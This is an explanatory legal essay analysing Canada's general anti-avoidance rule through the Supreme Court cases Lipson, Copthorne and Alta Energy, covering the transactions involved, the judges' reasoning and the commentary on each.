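In Canada, a person can deduct the interest on money borrowed to earn income from a business or property, but not the interest on a home mortgage, which is a personal expense. Someone with both capital and debt can therefore save tax by using the capital for the house and the debt for the investment. In *Singleton* (2001), a lawyer took $300,000 of his own capital out of his firm, bought a house with it, and borrowed to put the capital back. The Tax Court judge, Donald Bowman, refused the deduction, writing that the purpose of buying a home "cannot be altered by the shuffle of cheques", according to Investment Executive, a Canadian newspaper for financial advisers. The Supreme Court allowed the deduction because the lawyer had used the borrowed money directly to invest in his firm. The government had not relied on section 245.

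### How the Lipsons' money moved

In April 1994 Earl Lipson and his wife, Jordanna, agreed to buy a house in Toronto for $750,000. Earl owned shares in a family company, Lipson Family Investments, and he raised most of the price by selling some of them to Jordanna.

On August 31 the Bank of Montreal lent Jordanna $562,500 without security. She did not earn enough to pay the interest, and the bank agreed only because Earl had promised to repay the whole loan the next day. She used the money to buy 20 and five-sixths shares from Earl at market value, and he paid it to the seller of the house. On September 1 the bank lent the couple another $562,500, secured by a mortgage, and they used it to repay Jordanna's loan.

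The couple now had a house and a mortgage of $562,500, like any other buyers. The differences were that Jordanna owned shares that had been Earl's, and that Earl deducted the mortgage interest. He relied on four provisions:

- Paragraph 20(1)(c) allows the deduction of interest on money borrowed to earn income. Jordanna had borrowed to buy shares that paid dividends.
- Under subsection 20(3), a loan that repays an earlier loan takes on the earlier loan's use. The mortgage therefore counted as money borrowed to buy the shares.
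- Subsection 73(1) treats property that passes between spouses as sold at its original cost, so Earl had no taxable gain on the sale. He could have opted out of this treatment, but did not.
- Subsection 74.1(1), the attribution rule, treats income or loss from the transferred property as belonging to the spouse who transferred it. The dividends, less the interest, went onto Earl's tax return.

Earl claimed interest of $12,948.19 for 1994, $47,370.55 for 1995 and $44,572.95 for 1996, a total of $104,891.69. In 1995 the dividends were larger than the interest, so he had some income from the shares to report. In the other two years the interest was larger, and he could presumably set the loss against his other income. His brother Jordan carried out similar transactions and agreed that the result of Earl's case would decide his own.

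The Minister first refused the deductions, arguing that the true economic purpose of the borrowing was not to earn income. *Singleton* ruled out that argument, so the government turned to section 245. Earl conceded that the steps were avoidance transactions, and the government conceded that he could deduct the interest if section 245 did not apply, so the only remaining issue was whether the transactions were abusive.

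### Judging each step or the whole series

Bowman also heard the Lipsons' case in the Tax Court. As Investment Executive reported, he found it "passing strange" that Earl should deduct interest on money his wife had borrowed ostensibly to buy his shares. He held that the overall purpose of the series of transactions was to make the interest on a house deductible, and that the couple had misused all four provisions. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld his decision in 2007. Justice Noël accepted that no single step looked abusive by itself, but held that Bowman could consider the series as a whole.

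The Lipsons argued that a court should assess each step of their plan separately. They would probably have won on that approach, since Mrs. Lipson had simply bought shares with a loan, the couple had refinanced it, and the attribution rule had applied automatically. Bowman's approach, by contrast, would make abuse too easy to establish. The second part of the test already requires a purpose of saving tax, so if that purpose could also establish abuse, the last part would add very little.

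Justice LeBel, writing for the majority, took a position between the two. The government had to identify a particular transaction that was abusive, but a judge could read that transaction in light of the others. He found support in the statute, which refers to a series of transactions and covers abuse that results "directly or indirectly". He preferred the term "overall result" to overall purpose, because a taxpayer's motive does not decide whether a transaction is abusive. Binnie disagreed with LeBel about the outcome of the Lipsons' case, but agreed that a court should consider the whole series and focus on results. He went further than LeBel in calling Bowman's approach an error of law.

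### The majority tests the attribution rule

LeBel separated two tax benefits. Jordanna became entitled to deduct the interest, and Earl then used that deduction to reduce his own income. LeBel matched Jordanna's entitlement with the two interest provisions and Earl's use of the deduction with the two provisions on spouses.

The government lost on the first benefit. It had argued that deducting interest on a home defeated the purpose of paragraph 20(1)(c), since the Act elsewhere prohibits the deduction of personal expenses. LeBel answered that Jordanna had paid for the shares with debt and Earl had paid for the house with the proceeds of his shares, and that to that point the transactions were "unimpeachable". All seven judges agreed that the couple had not abused the interest provisions. *Mr. Lipson goes to Ottawa*, a commentary by the law firm Gowling WLG, describes this as some comfort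 to people who wanted to follow Singleton's example.

The second benefit decided the case. Canada taxes spouses as individuals, so a couple can save tax by moving income to the spouse with the lower tax rate. LeBel described the attribution rule as an anti-avoidance provision that stops spouses from using their relationship to reduce tax when they transfer property. Before the sale, Earl had no interest to deduct from his dividends. Afterwards he did, so he paid less tax on the same dividends, which could not have happened if he had sold the shares to a stranger. LeBel concluded that the Lipsons had used this anti-avoidance rule to avoid tax.

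The government wanted to tax Earl on the dividends without letting him deduct the interest. The Lipsons said this was impossible, because the attribution rule transfers only the net income or loss. LeBel used the powers in subsection 245(5) to leave the dividends with Earl and return the interest deduction to Jordanna.

### Binnie's objection to the purpose

Binnie called the plan "*Singleton* with a spousal twist". The government had not asked the Court to reconsider *Singleton* and seemed to accept that Jordanna could have deducted the interest herself. Binnie could not see why the deduction became abusive when the Act moved it to her husband.

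Binnie's main argument was that subsection 74.1(1) attributes "income or loss", so Parliament had expected losses as well as income to pass between spouses. The government's lawyer agreed at the hearing that a loss could pass from the lower-income spouse to the higher-income one. In Binnie's view, a husband who sells shares to his wife without paying tax on the gain should go on reporting whatever the shares earn or lose. He concluded that the Lipsons had fulfilled the provisions' purpose, because Parliament had designed them to work this way. He complained that the government was treating the attribution rule as if it transferred income but not losses.

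He also thought LeBel's account of the purpose was far too broad. It could apply whenever a spouse with a lower income borrowed to buy shares from the other at market value, unless the seller opted out of the tax deferral. The sale to Jordanna also had real effects. She owned the shares, and her ownership could matter a good deal because many marriages end. Binnie thought the government had offered "vague generalities" instead of the specific purpose that *Canada Trustco* required.

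LeBel's account explains why Parliament would ignore a transfer between spouses when it taxes the income, since the transfer could otherwise lower the couple's tax. It explains less well why Parliament wrote "or loss", and he did not say how an ordinary sale between spouses would escape his reasoning. He could have relied on the narrower ground that Jordanna could not afford the interest and her loan lasted one day. He mentioned both facts but based his finding of abuse on the couple's relationship, which all married couples have.

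### Rothstein and the specific rule

Rothstein thought the Court was testing the wrong provision. Under subsection 74.5(11), the attribution rules do not apply to a transfer if one of the main reasons for it was to reduce the tax on income from the property. He considered the Lipsons' sale to be such a transfer, so in his view the attribution rule had never applied to Earl and Earl could not have abused it.

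This led to a wider argument that a specific anti-avoidance rule displaces the general one. Section 245 denies a benefit that would exist "but for this section", and a court looks for abuse by reading the Act as if section 245 were not there. If another provision already denies the benefit, there is no benefit left for section 245 to deny. The Court had also called section 245 a provision of last resort in 2005. Rothstein concluded that the Minister had to use the specific rule, and that this part of the reassessment failed because he had not done so.

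Both sides had told the Court subsection 74.5(11) did not apply. The government's lawyer said the real aim was to get the interest deduction to Earl, not merely to reduce tax on the dividends. Rothstein answered that the interest had to cancel out the dividends before any of it could reduce Earl's other income, so reducing tax on the dividends was necessarily one of the main reasons. He added that an agreement between the parties cannot stop a law from applying.

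LeBel would not decide the case on a ground that both sides had rejected throughout. He doubted that the specific rule could deal with such a complex series of transactions, and he held that a court should not refuse to apply section 245 merely because a more specific provision "might also apply". Binnie also wanted to leave the specific rule for a case where someone relied on it. Six of the seven judges therefore left open whether subsection 74.5(11) covered a sale like this one.

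The choice of rule affected the tax owed as well as the reasoning. In a hypothetical year, the shares pay $30,000 in dividends and the interest is $45,000.

| Outcome | Earl reports | Jordanna reports |
|---|---|---|
| No transactions | $30,000 of dividends | Nothing |
| The Lipsons' method | A loss of $15,000 | Nothing |
| The majority's remedy | $30,000 of dividends | A deduction of $45,000 |
| The specific rule | Nothing | A loss of $15,000 |

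The majority's remedy puts Earl back where he started. The specific rule would have been easier for the government to use, because it requires no proof of abuse, but it would have moved the dividends to Jordanna along with the interest. Rothstein accepted that this might look anomalous, since Earl would also keep the deferral of tax on his gain, and said the Minister could ask Parliament to change the rule. His own result is odder, since the Minister's choice of the wrong provision would have let Earl keep a deduction that Rothstein believed the Act did not allow.

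### How much uncertainty the majority accepted

The Lipsons warned that a decision against them would make tax planning uncertain. LeBel accepted that it may not always be obvious whether a transaction defeats a provision's purpose, but replied that some uncertainty is inherent whenever a court applies law to unique facts. He said that wanting to avoid this uncertainty could not justify ignoring a rule Parliament had plainly meant to apply to transactions that look valid. He thought Binnie's approach "essentially guts" section 245. Binnie thought this a "somewhat apocalyptic" way to describe a disagreement about whether the government had proved its case.

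LeBel is right that no general rule of this kind can be wholly predictable. But the judges disagreed over what a provision was for and whether another one displaced section 245, not over unusual facts. The parties had agreed on the facts in writing, and even a taxpayer who knew everything about the transactions could not have settled either point in advance.

The split is also hard to reconcile with the rule that a taxpayer gets the benefit of the doubt when abuse is unclear, since two of the judges saw no abuse. LeBel wrote that the government must prove abuse on the balance of probabilities, and he did not discuss the benefit of the doubt. He quoted the 2005 wording of subsection 245(4), which had dropped the double negative, but did not say whether the change mattered.

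Commentators noticed the uncertainty at once. York University's *The Uncertain Demise of the Duke of Westminster* (2009) called the majority's reasons "somewhat disappointing" because they left the limits of the rule unclear. Harris's *Lipson creates General Anti-Avoidance Rule uncertainty* (2009) reported similar concern among tax lawyers. Krishna's *Line Between Planning and Tax Abuse Unclear* (2009) advised lawyers to evaluate transactions carefully when writing opinions for clients. Krishna's textbook had not settled the matter, since LeBel and Rothstein both cited it. McCarthy Tétrault's *The Supreme Court Of Canada On Tax Avoidance* (2009), from the firm that had represented the Lipsons, pointed out that judges had reached different conclusions on the same facts.

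All three opinions relied on *Canada Trustco*, which shows that judges can agree on a test and still disagree on its result. They must still choose which provision to examine and how broadly to describe its purpose, and in *Lipson* those choices decided who won. Such choices do not always divide a court. According to Mondaq's *Crown Wins GAAR Case in the Supreme Court of Canada*, all seven *Lipson* judges also heard the Court's next case on the rule, *Copthorne*, and Rothstein wrote the unanimous decision in December 2011.

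## Copthorne shows how a court finds the purpose behind a provision

The Supreme Court of Canada heard *Copthorne Holdings Ltd. v. Minister of National Revenue* (2011) in January of that year and decided it eleven months later. All nine judges agreed, although according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Bad News for Aggressive Taxpayers*, many people had speculated that they were divided again, as they had been in *Lipson*. Justice Rothstein's judgment upheld the government's assessment because the taxpayer had got around a few words in brackets in the rules on company mergers. To reach that result, the judges had to explain why Parliament had included those words.

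### Paid-up capital

The money investors pay a company for new shares generally becomes the company's paid-up capital, which stays the same even if the business later loses the money. The Act treats paid-up capital as money that has already been taxed, so the company can return it to shareholders tax-free. If the company redeems shares (buys them back) for more than their paid-up capital, subsection 84(3) treats the excess as a taxable dividend.

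The Federal Court of Appeal's *Copthorne Holdings Ltd. v. Her Majesty the Queen* (2009) gives an example. A person pays $100 for a share in a new company, which uses the money to buy a share in its own new subsidiary. Each company now has paid-up capital of $100, although only $100 came from outside. The duplication does no harm while one company owns the other, because any capital the subsidiary returns goes to its parent. If the two merge, the subsidiary's shares and their paid-up capital disappear, leaving only the parent's $100.

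The rule is different for sister companies, meaning companies with the same owner. When they merge, the new company keeps the paid-up capital of both.

The Canada Revenue Agency gives a simplified example of how a group can exploit the difference. A foreign parent owns Canco, which has paid-up capital of $100 million. Canco owns Subco, which has paid-up capital of $40 million but is worth only $2 million. If Canco and Subco merged, the new company would have $100 million of paid-up capital. Instead, Canco first sells Subco to another foreign company in the group for $2 million. Canco and Subco then merge as sister companies, and the new company has $140 million of paid-up capital. The group can take an extra $40 million out of Canada as a return of capital, although nobody outside the group has invested more.

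The scheme depends on Subco having lost most of its value. If Subco had still been worth $40 million, the buyer would have had to pay Canco that much for it, and new money would have matched the extra capital.

### How $96.7 million became $164.1 million

Copthorne Holdings belonged to a group of companies controlled by the Hong Kong businessman Li Ka-shing and his son Victor. It owned the Harbour Castle hotel in Toronto from 1981 to 1989 and sold it at a large capital gain. Another company in the group, VHHC Holdings, had invested in Husky Oil shares, which fell sharply in value. In 1992 the group moved VHHC Holdings under Copthorne so that Copthorne could set the loss on the shares against its gain on the hotel, a step the government did not challenge.

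VHHC Holdings was now almost worthless, but its shares still had $67,401,279 of paid-up capital. In 1993 the family decided to merge it with Copthorne, partly to simplify the group. They recognized that merging a parent with its subsidiary would eliminate the $67.4 million, so Copthorne first sold VHHC Holdings to Big City, Copthorne's Dutch parent. The Tax Court of Canada's *Copthorne Holdings Ltd. v. Her Majesty the Queen* (2007) gives the price as $1,000.

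| Date | Step | Paid-up capital |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 1991 | Investors in the group put $96.7 million into VHHC Investments, which uses $67.4 million of it to buy shares in VHHC Holdings | $96.7 million in one company and $67.4 million in the other, partly from the same money |
| 1992 | VHHC Investments sells VHHC Holdings to Copthorne for $1,000 | No change |
| July 7, 1993 | Copthorne sells VHHC Holdings to Big City for $1,000 | No change, but the companies are now sisters |
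| January 1, 1994 | Copthorne and VHHC Holdings merge | $67.4 million in the merged company |
| January 1995 | The merged company merges with VHHC Investments | $164.1 million |
| January 1995 | The new company redeems shares from its owner in Barbados for $142.0 million | The payment equals the paid-up capital of the redeemed shares |

Canadian companies must withhold tax from dividends they pay to foreign shareholders and send it to the government. Copthorne withheld nothing because the payment matched the paid-up capital. The Minister reduced the paid-up capital of the whole class of shares by $67,401,280, or about 41 percent, which made $58,325,223 of the payment a dividend. The rate under Canada's treaty with Barbados was 15 percent, so Copthorne owed $8,748,783. The Minister also imposed a 10 percent penalty for failing to withhold, but the Tax Court cancelled it.

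### Linking the 1993 sale to the 1995 redemption

Copthorne disputed each step of the test from *Canada Trustco*. It argued that it had received no tax benefit, because it would never have merged the two companies as parent and subsidiary. The judges replied that a court should consider what a company would have done if it "did not stand to gain from the tax benefit". Copthorne had no apparent reason to sell VHHC Holdings before the merger except to protect the paid-up capital.

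At the second step, Copthorne argued that the transactions as a whole were meant to use losses and simplify the group, and that the sale shared this purpose. But subsection 245(3) applies to a series if any one transaction in it was done mainly for tax reasons. As the Federal Court of Appeal observed, turning a subsidiary into a sister company did not simplify anything. The two sides had also signed a statement of facts indicating that the sale was meant to preserve the paid-up capital.

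Copthorne had a better argument about timing. The 1993 sale saved no tax by itself. The benefit arose only with the redemption about eighteen months later, so section 245 could apply only if both belonged to the same series of transactions. Under the ordinary test, the later steps must already be planned when the first takes place, and in 1993 nobody had planned the redemption. The family had kept the paid-up capital because it might be useful one day. They decided on the redemption after June 1994, when the Department of Finance proposed changes that would have hurt a bond-trading business Copthorne owned through Barbados. They chose to dispose of the business and take the proceeds out of Canada.

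The government relied on subsection 248(10), which adds to a series any related transaction completed "in contemplation of" it. Copthorne argued that people contemplate things in advance, so the subsection could add an earlier transaction to a later series but not a later transaction to an earlier series. The Court had already rejected that reading in *Canada Trustco*, and Rothstein declined to reopen the point. He noted that the subsection does not specify when the contemplation must happen and that Parliament had enacted it to widen the meaning of a series.

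The three courts described the necessary connection differently. The Tax Court found a "strong nexus" between the sale and the redemption. The Federal Court of Appeal required only that the earlier series be "a motivating factor" in the later transaction. The Supreme Court required that the taxpayer took the series into account, making the later transaction because of the series or in relation to it. This standard requires less than a strong nexus but more than a mere possibility or an extremely remote connection. The time and events between the steps can matter. Copthorne lost on this point because the redemption used the capital that the sale had saved.

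This test is hard to escape for anyone who stores up a tax advantage and uses it later. A company that wants to return capital tax-free has to know how much paid-up capital it has, so it will usually take into account whatever preserved that capital. The limit on remote connections would mainly protect someone who later acquired the company without knowing where its paid-up capital came from. Timing may also matter less now. Since 2022, a tax benefit has included preserving an amount that could reduce tax later, so the Minister could presumably challenge a sale like Copthorne's without waiting for a redemption.

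### Text, context and purpose

At the last step, the Minister had to show abuse. Rothstein wrote that section 245 gives courts the "unusual duty of going behind the words of the legislation". He also reaffirmed the rule from *Canada Trustco* that the taxpayer gets the benefit of the doubt.

He began with the text of subsection 87(3), which prevents a merged company from having more paid-up capital than the merging companies had in total. The words in brackets leave out of that total any shares that one merging company holds in another. Copthorne held no shares in VHHC Holdings when the two merged, so the bracketed words did not apply. Copthorne accepted that they would have applied if it had not made the sale.

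The context was the other provisions on paid-up capital. Subsection 89(1) defines it as the amount under company law, with the adjustments that the Act lists. Subsection 84(3) taxes the part of a redemption payment that exceeds paid-up capital. Paid-up capital after a merger therefore matters because it sets the amount that shareholders can later take out without tax.

To find the purpose, Rothstein had to explain why Parliament would cancel a subsidiary's paid-up capital but let sister companies keep theirs. According to the official summary in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Bulletin of Proceedings* (2011), he concluded that the bracketed words stop shareholders from merging a parent and subsidiary to take out, as a tax-free return of capital, more than they invested in the companies from taxed funds.

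He then compared the transactions with this purpose. The investors had put in $96,736,845. The sale to Big City allowed the group to add another $67,401,279 that came from the same investment. The redemption alone paid out about $45 million more than the total invested. The sale complied with subsection 87(3) but defeated its purpose, so it was abusive.

Rothstein warned judges not to confuse the rationale of a provision with "a value judgment of what is right or wrong", or with theories about what tax law should do. In the same case, the Tax Court judge had written of a "very blatant advantage" and an "unfair advantage", and had objected to the "stripping of surplus", or taking profits out of a company without paying the tax on a dividend. Rothstein held that a judge may base a finding of abuse on a broad policy against surplus stripping only if that policy is attached to the provisions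 in the case. The CRA still lists its example of Canco and Subco under the heading "surplus stripping", but it names particular sections that it says such transactions defeat.

### Whether silence means permission

No provision of the Act expressly taxed the payment to Barbados. The definition of paid-up capital refers to more than a dozen provisions that adjust the amount, and none of them dealt with a subsidiary that became a sister company before a merger. Copthorne argued that Parliament had stated when paid-up capital should be reduced and had therefore chosen not to reduce it in other cases. Lawyers call this an argument from implied exclusion. People reason the same way when they see a sign that bans dogs and cats from a shop and conclude that parrots are allowed.

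Rothstein rejected the argument because it relied only on the text. Every taxpayer who faces section 245 has complied with the text of some provision, so if silence meant permission, the rule could never apply. But he accepted that some provisions may have a rationale no broader than their wording. In those cases, a transaction that complies with the wording also fits the purpose.

This partly reconciles the 2005 cases, in which the Court treated similar silences differently. A judge cannot treat the lack of a specific prohibition as decisive, but can still treat it as evidence of what Parliament wanted. For example, the long list of adjustments to paid-up capital could mean that Parliament had considered the subject carefully and left Copthorne's transaction alone. It could equally mean that Parliament repeatedly tried to keep paid-up capital in line with real investment and had not thought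 of this way around the rules. Rothstein did not say how to recognize a provision whose rationale is no broader than its wording. Nor did the case settle what a court should infer when Parliament learns of a gap and leaves it open, which judges considered later in *Quebecor* and *DAC*.

### Whether the judges found the purpose or supplied it

The bicycle deduction shows why context matters to this method. Suppose the Act says only that people may deduct the price of a bicycle. A judge might think that Parliament wanted less traffic, healthier citizens or more business for bicycle shops, and would have little basis for choosing. Now suppose that the next provision lets people deduct the cost of bus passes, and that the definition of a bicycle excludes exercise bicycles. Less traffic explains both details, while the other two purposes do not. The judge is still making an inference, but another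 judge can check it against the Act.

Rothstein's account of subsection 87(3) passes this kind of check. It explains why Parliament treated subsidiaries and sister companies differently. Sisters usually raise their capital separately, while a subsidiary may have received its capital from its parent. The account also leaves room for ordinary planning. Someone who had invested $100 million in one company and a separate $40 million in another could merge them and keep $140 million of paid-up capital.

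The bracketed words may instead have a narrower purpose, which is to record that shares that no longer exist have no paid-up capital. A company cannot normally own shares in itself, so a subsidiary's shares disappear when it merges with its parent. If that is the whole purpose of the words, they do not concern sister companies, whose shares belong to someone else, and Copthorne did not defeat that purpose.

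The Federal Court of Appeal's reasoning helps to answer this. Paid-up capital helps to finance the property a company owns. When a parent merges with its subsidiary, the parent's shares in the subsidiary, which were part of its property, cease to exist. The capital that financed those shares should disappear too, or the merged company would count the same money twice. So even if the bracketed words record a consequence of company law, that consequence exists for the same reason that Rothstein gave.

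The three courts reached this idea through different provisions. The Tax Court relied on the definition of paid-up capital, subsection 84(3) and subsection 87(3) together. The Federal Court of Appeal thought that the taxpayer had abused only the definition, and through it the company law of Alberta, although neither side had put the Alberta statute before the court. The Supreme Court relied mainly on subsection 87(3). Each choice led to the same result, unlike in *Lipson*, where the choice of provision decided who won. That makes it less likely that the judges started from their own view that double counting was wrong and then looked for a provision to support it.

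*Copthorne* is hardest to reconcile with *Canada Trustco*, where the Court did not ask why depreciation is based on cost. Had the Court taken the same approach in *Copthorne*, it could have said that subsection 87(3) exists to add up the paid-up capital of sister companies, and the taxpayer would have won. In *Deans Knight* (2023), the Court returned to this problem and distinguished a provision's rationale from the means Parliament chose to carry it out.

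Practitioners disagreed about how much *Copthorne* had settled. Mondaq's *Implications of Copthorne on Tax Planning* told taxpayers that the test was now clear. A month later, Goldberg's *Copthorne* reported that most writers admired the reasons but were disappointed by how little guidance they gave. The law firm Blakes noted in its bulletin *Copthorne* (2011) that the Court had warned against value judgments but had itself objected to "artificial" preservation of paid-up capital. The firm expected judges to keep disagreeing about the rationale of provisions where the rest of the Act offers little help. Subsection 87(3) was relatively easy because it contained an exception that needed explaining, and because the purpose Rothstein found could be checked by adding up what the investors had paid in.

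## Alta Energy tests the rule against treaty shopping

*Canada v. Alta Energy Luxembourg S.A.R.L.* (2021) was the Supreme Court of Canada's first judgment on whether a taxpayer had abused a tax treaty under section 245. Parliament alone wrote most of the provisions in the earlier cases and could amend them whenever it disliked a result, but Canada needs another government's agreement to write or change a treaty. The judges split six to three, partly over how much that difference matters.

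### Treaties, residence and treaty shopping

When a company based in one country earns income in another, both countries may want to tax that income. A tax treaty divides the right to tax between the source country, where the income arises, and the residence country, where the company is based, so that the same income isn't taxed twice.

Canada normally charges 25 percent tax on dividends paid to foreign shareholders, but its treaty with Barbados can lower the rate to 15 percent and its treaty with Luxembourg to 5 percent. These differences encourage treaty shopping, in which investors from elsewhere set up a company in a treaty country to use the treaty. This is often easy, because many countries, including Canada, treat any company incorporated under their law as a resident, even if it has no staff or office there.

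After 1988, lawyers disputed whether section 245 applied to treaty benefits. In 2001 Canada's Auditor General reported that companies were exploiting the treaty with Barbados, which did not tax capital gains. One foreign company had moved its residence there and then claimed an exemption on the sale of Canadian shares. Parliament settled the dispute with its 2005 amendment to subsection 245(4) and declared in a separate statute on treaty interpretation that section 245 "applies to any benefit provided under the convention".

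The government still lost its next important case, against MIL (Investments). MIL was a Cayman Islands company that moved its legal home to Luxembourg in July 1995, according to its submissions recorded in a preliminary ruling of the Tax Court of Canada. It owned shares in a Canadian company, Diamond Field Resources, and the Tax Court of Canada (2006) put its gain from selling shares at $425,853,942. MIL admitted that the move was an avoidance transaction, but the trial judge held that the main sale, in August 1996, was not part of the same series of transactions because the people in charge did not intend to sell when the earlier steps ended.

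The Federal Court of Appeal (2007) did not need to decide that point. In a nine-paragraph judgment delivered on the day of the hearing, Justice Pelletier found no purpose behind the treaty exemption that would justify departing from its words. The government had suggested that the exemption was meant only for portfolio investments or non-controlling stakes. He answered that the two countries could easily have written that limit into the treaty, and that the government had not explained why control should shift the right to tax from Luxembourg to Canada.

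### How the shale company came to Luxembourg

In April 2011 Alta Resources, a Texas oil and gas firm, and Blackstone, a New York private equity firm, founded a Delaware company to acquire shale properties. Its subsidiary, Alta Canada, invested almost $300 million in drilling and recovery rights in Alberta. Tax advisers warned the owners that Canada would tax their gain if they sold the subsidiary, because Canada's treaty with the United States let Canada tax gains on shares that derive their value from Canadian land. They added that some other treaties contained an exemption.

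The owners then took these steps:

1. In April 2012 they formed Alta Luxembourg. Its shares went to a new partnership in Alberta, which left the same people effectively in control.
2. On the same day, Alta Luxembourg bought Alta Canada from the Delaware company. This sale was taxable in Canada.
3. In September 2013 Alta Luxembourg sold Alta Canada to Chevron for about $680 million, making a gain of more than $380 million.
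4. Alta Luxembourg directed the proceeds, less an amount for the Minister, to the partnership, so it never received any of the money itself.

Canada taxed half of a capital gain at the time. At an illustrative rate of 25 percent, the tax on a $380 million gain would have been about $48 million.

Alta Luxembourg used Luxembourg's treaty with Canada but had almost no presence in Luxembourg. A local service firm answered its calls through a switchboard, hosted its board meetings and supplied some of its managers, who never met the others. A senior managing director of the private equity firm had explained that the money would flow through the various entities and "no Canadian taxes will be paid". Alta Luxembourg did no other business after the sale to Chevron.

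Its claim depended on three articles of the treaty, which Canada and Luxembourg had signed in 1999:

- Under Article 1, the treaty applies to "residents of one or both of the Contracting States".
- Article 4 leaves each country's own law to decide who is a resident, as long as the person is "liable to tax" there because of a link such as residence or place of management.
- Article 13 lets Canada tax a Luxembourg resident's gain on a substantial holding of shares whose value comes mainly from Canadian land. But it does not count land, other than rental property, "in which the business of the company" was carried on. Most other gains are "taxable only" in the seller's country of residence.

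The Minister first argued that Alta Canada had not carried on business in its oil and gas properties. The Tax Court disagreed, and she did not appeal that finding. She also accepted that Alta Luxembourg was a resident of Luxembourg. Alta Luxembourg admitted that it had obtained a tax benefit through an avoidance transaction, so the only remaining issue was abuse. Alta Luxembourg won in the Tax Court and before a unanimous Federal Court of Appeal.

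### The majority's argument from the bargain

Justice Côté, writing for the majority, treated a tax treaty as both a statute and a contract. In her view, a judge must give effect to what both countries intended and cannot use section 245 to "judicially amend or renegotiate" the treaty on one country's behalf.

The Minister argued that the treaty was meant only for people with "sufficient substantive economic connections" to their country of residence. Côté observed that Articles 1 and 4 contain no such words. The negotiators had taken both articles from the model treaty of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Many OECD countries decide a company's residence by where it is incorporated, because that test is simple and certain. Côté reasoned that if Canada and Luxembourg had wanted a different test, they would have made this clear.

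The Minister also relied on economic allegiance, the principle that income should be taxed by the country with the closest economic connection to it. Côté accepted that this principle explains most of Article 13, but said it does not explain the exemption for business property. A business that operates on Alberta land is most closely connected to Canada, yet the exemption gives the tax to Luxembourg. She concluded that Canada had given up this revenue to attract foreign investment in assets such as mines, hotels and oil shale. Few tax treaties contain the exemption, so she thought Canada had included it deliberately.

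Côté then considered what Canada knew in 1999. Luxembourg was a well-known tax haven. Since the 1970s, the OECD had been criticizing conduit companies, which investors create in a country to claim treaty benefits they could not claim directly. Governments could choose from several clauses to stop this, and Canada had used some of them.

| Clause | Effect | Canada's use of it at the time |
|---|---|---|
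| Exclusion | Denies the treaty to certain kinds of company | Luxembourg treaty, for companies under special holding-company laws |
| Look-through | Denies benefits to companies that residents of a third country own, unless they do real business | Treaties with Kazakhstan and Peru |
| Beneficial ownership | Reserves a benefit for the real owner of the income | Luxembourg treaty, for dividends, interest and royalties but not capital gains |
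| Subject to tax | Gives up tax on a gain only if the other country taxes it | Not in the Luxembourg treaty |
| Purpose test | Withdraws certain benefits from a transaction whose purpose was to obtain them | Treaties with Nigeria, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Peru |

From this record, Côté concluded that the two countries had deliberately protected some benefits from conduit companies and left this exemption "unguarded". She cited a 1992 Department of Finance statement that its international tax policy had generally favoured competitiveness over revenue. She accepted, following *Copthorne*, that the absence of a specific rule does not always prevent a finding of abuse. But she wrote that Parliament had enacted section 245 to catch unforeseen strategies, and that this one was familiar. In her view, Canada wanted to keep the investment it had bargained for and also collect the tax.

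### The dissent's argument from economic ties

Justices Rowe and Martin, with whom Chief Justice Wagner agreed, thought the lower courts had restated Article 13 without asking why it allocates tax as it does. In their view, the whole article, including the exemption, rested on economic allegiance. On their account, Canada normally has the stronger claim to tax gains on Canadian land, but when a company runs a business on that land, the business contributes more to the value than the land does. The owner is then presumed to have benefited more from the laws and commercial environment of its home country, so that country taxes the gain.

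If that is the reason for the exemption, it makes sense only for an owner with a real connection to Luxembourg. The dissenting judges called Alta Luxembourg "an empty shell" and thought the abuse was clear. They also disputed that the transactions served the aim of attracting investment. The owners already held the Alberta properties and, in the dissenters' view, used Luxembourg only to cash out without paying tax.

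The dissenting judges gave almost no weight to the clauses that Canada had left out of the treaty, because "Canada certainly did not give up the GAAR" when it negotiated. They regarded the 2005 amendment as Parliament's answer to schemes like this one, since the Auditor General's example from Barbados was so similar. They accepted that choosing a favourable treaty is not abusive in itself, but they considered it abusive when the treaty divides taxing rights according to economic ties and the company claiming the benefit has none.

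### Whether a treaty deserves a narrower reading

Judges have good reason to be more cautious with a treaty than with a statute. Parliament can amend a Canadian provision if a judge misunderstands its purpose, but Luxembourg cannot correct a Canadian judge, so a mistake about a treaty's purpose may change terms that another country agreed to. When the OECD described treaty shopping as an abuse in its 2003 commentary on the model treaty, Luxembourg formally recorded its disagreement with the commentary on how far countries could apply their own anti-abuse rules to treaties. The commentary that applied in 1999 had indicated that such rules needed to be in the treaty itself.

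But the Vienna Convention, which governs how countries interpret treaties, still requires a judge to consider context and purpose as well as text. Côté herself wrote that this method was not radically different from the one for Canadian statutes. A treaty's contractual nature mainly affects whose intentions count.

The majority also relied on a presumption that each country knew the other's tax system. This helps the government too, because section 245 was already eleven years old when the countries signed the treaty, so Luxembourg should have known that Canada had a general rule against abuse. But Luxembourg had less reason to expect the rule to override the treaty, since Parliament did not settle that until 2005.

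Côté inferred the bargain from Canada's general policy, its other treaties and the clauses this treaty lacked, without citing any record of the negotiations. In Tax Notes, Jinyan Li asked how far judges in one country may attribute intentions to both countries' negotiators, and argued that text and context should count for more than such inferences.

Canada's treaties with Kazakhstan and Peru are good evidence for Côté, because they show that Canada knew how to exclude conduit companies generally and was willing to do so. The purpose tests she cited and the beneficial ownership requirement are weaker evidence, because both are in the articles on dividends, interest and royalties. The dissent quoted a 2008 paper for the United Nations which found that no country applied a beneficial ownership requirement to capital gains in its treaties. Canada may therefore have left gains unprotected because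 that was the usual practice, without deciding to let conduits use the exemption.

The majority's position is also hard to reconcile with Canada's treaty with the United States, in which Canada kept the right to tax Americans on gains like this one. That right is worth little if Americans can avoid the tax by forming a company in Luxembourg. Côté believed that Canada had weighed this and preferred the investment. That is possible, but a government that wanted to exempt Americans could have done so directly.

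It is also hard to see from the dissent why a business in Alberta should have its closest ties with Luxembourg, even if its owner really is based there. The dissenting judges did not say how much of a connection would be enough. Alta Luxembourg had so little that they did not need to, but this leaves it unclear whether an investor who rented an office and hired two employees there would have enough.

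On balance, the result is easier to defend than the majority's account of the bargain. The Minister had to show clearly that the exemption depended on a real economic connection. The wording, the model treaty and Canada's practice elsewhere left room for doubt, and under *Canada Trustco* the taxpayer gets the benefit of the doubt.

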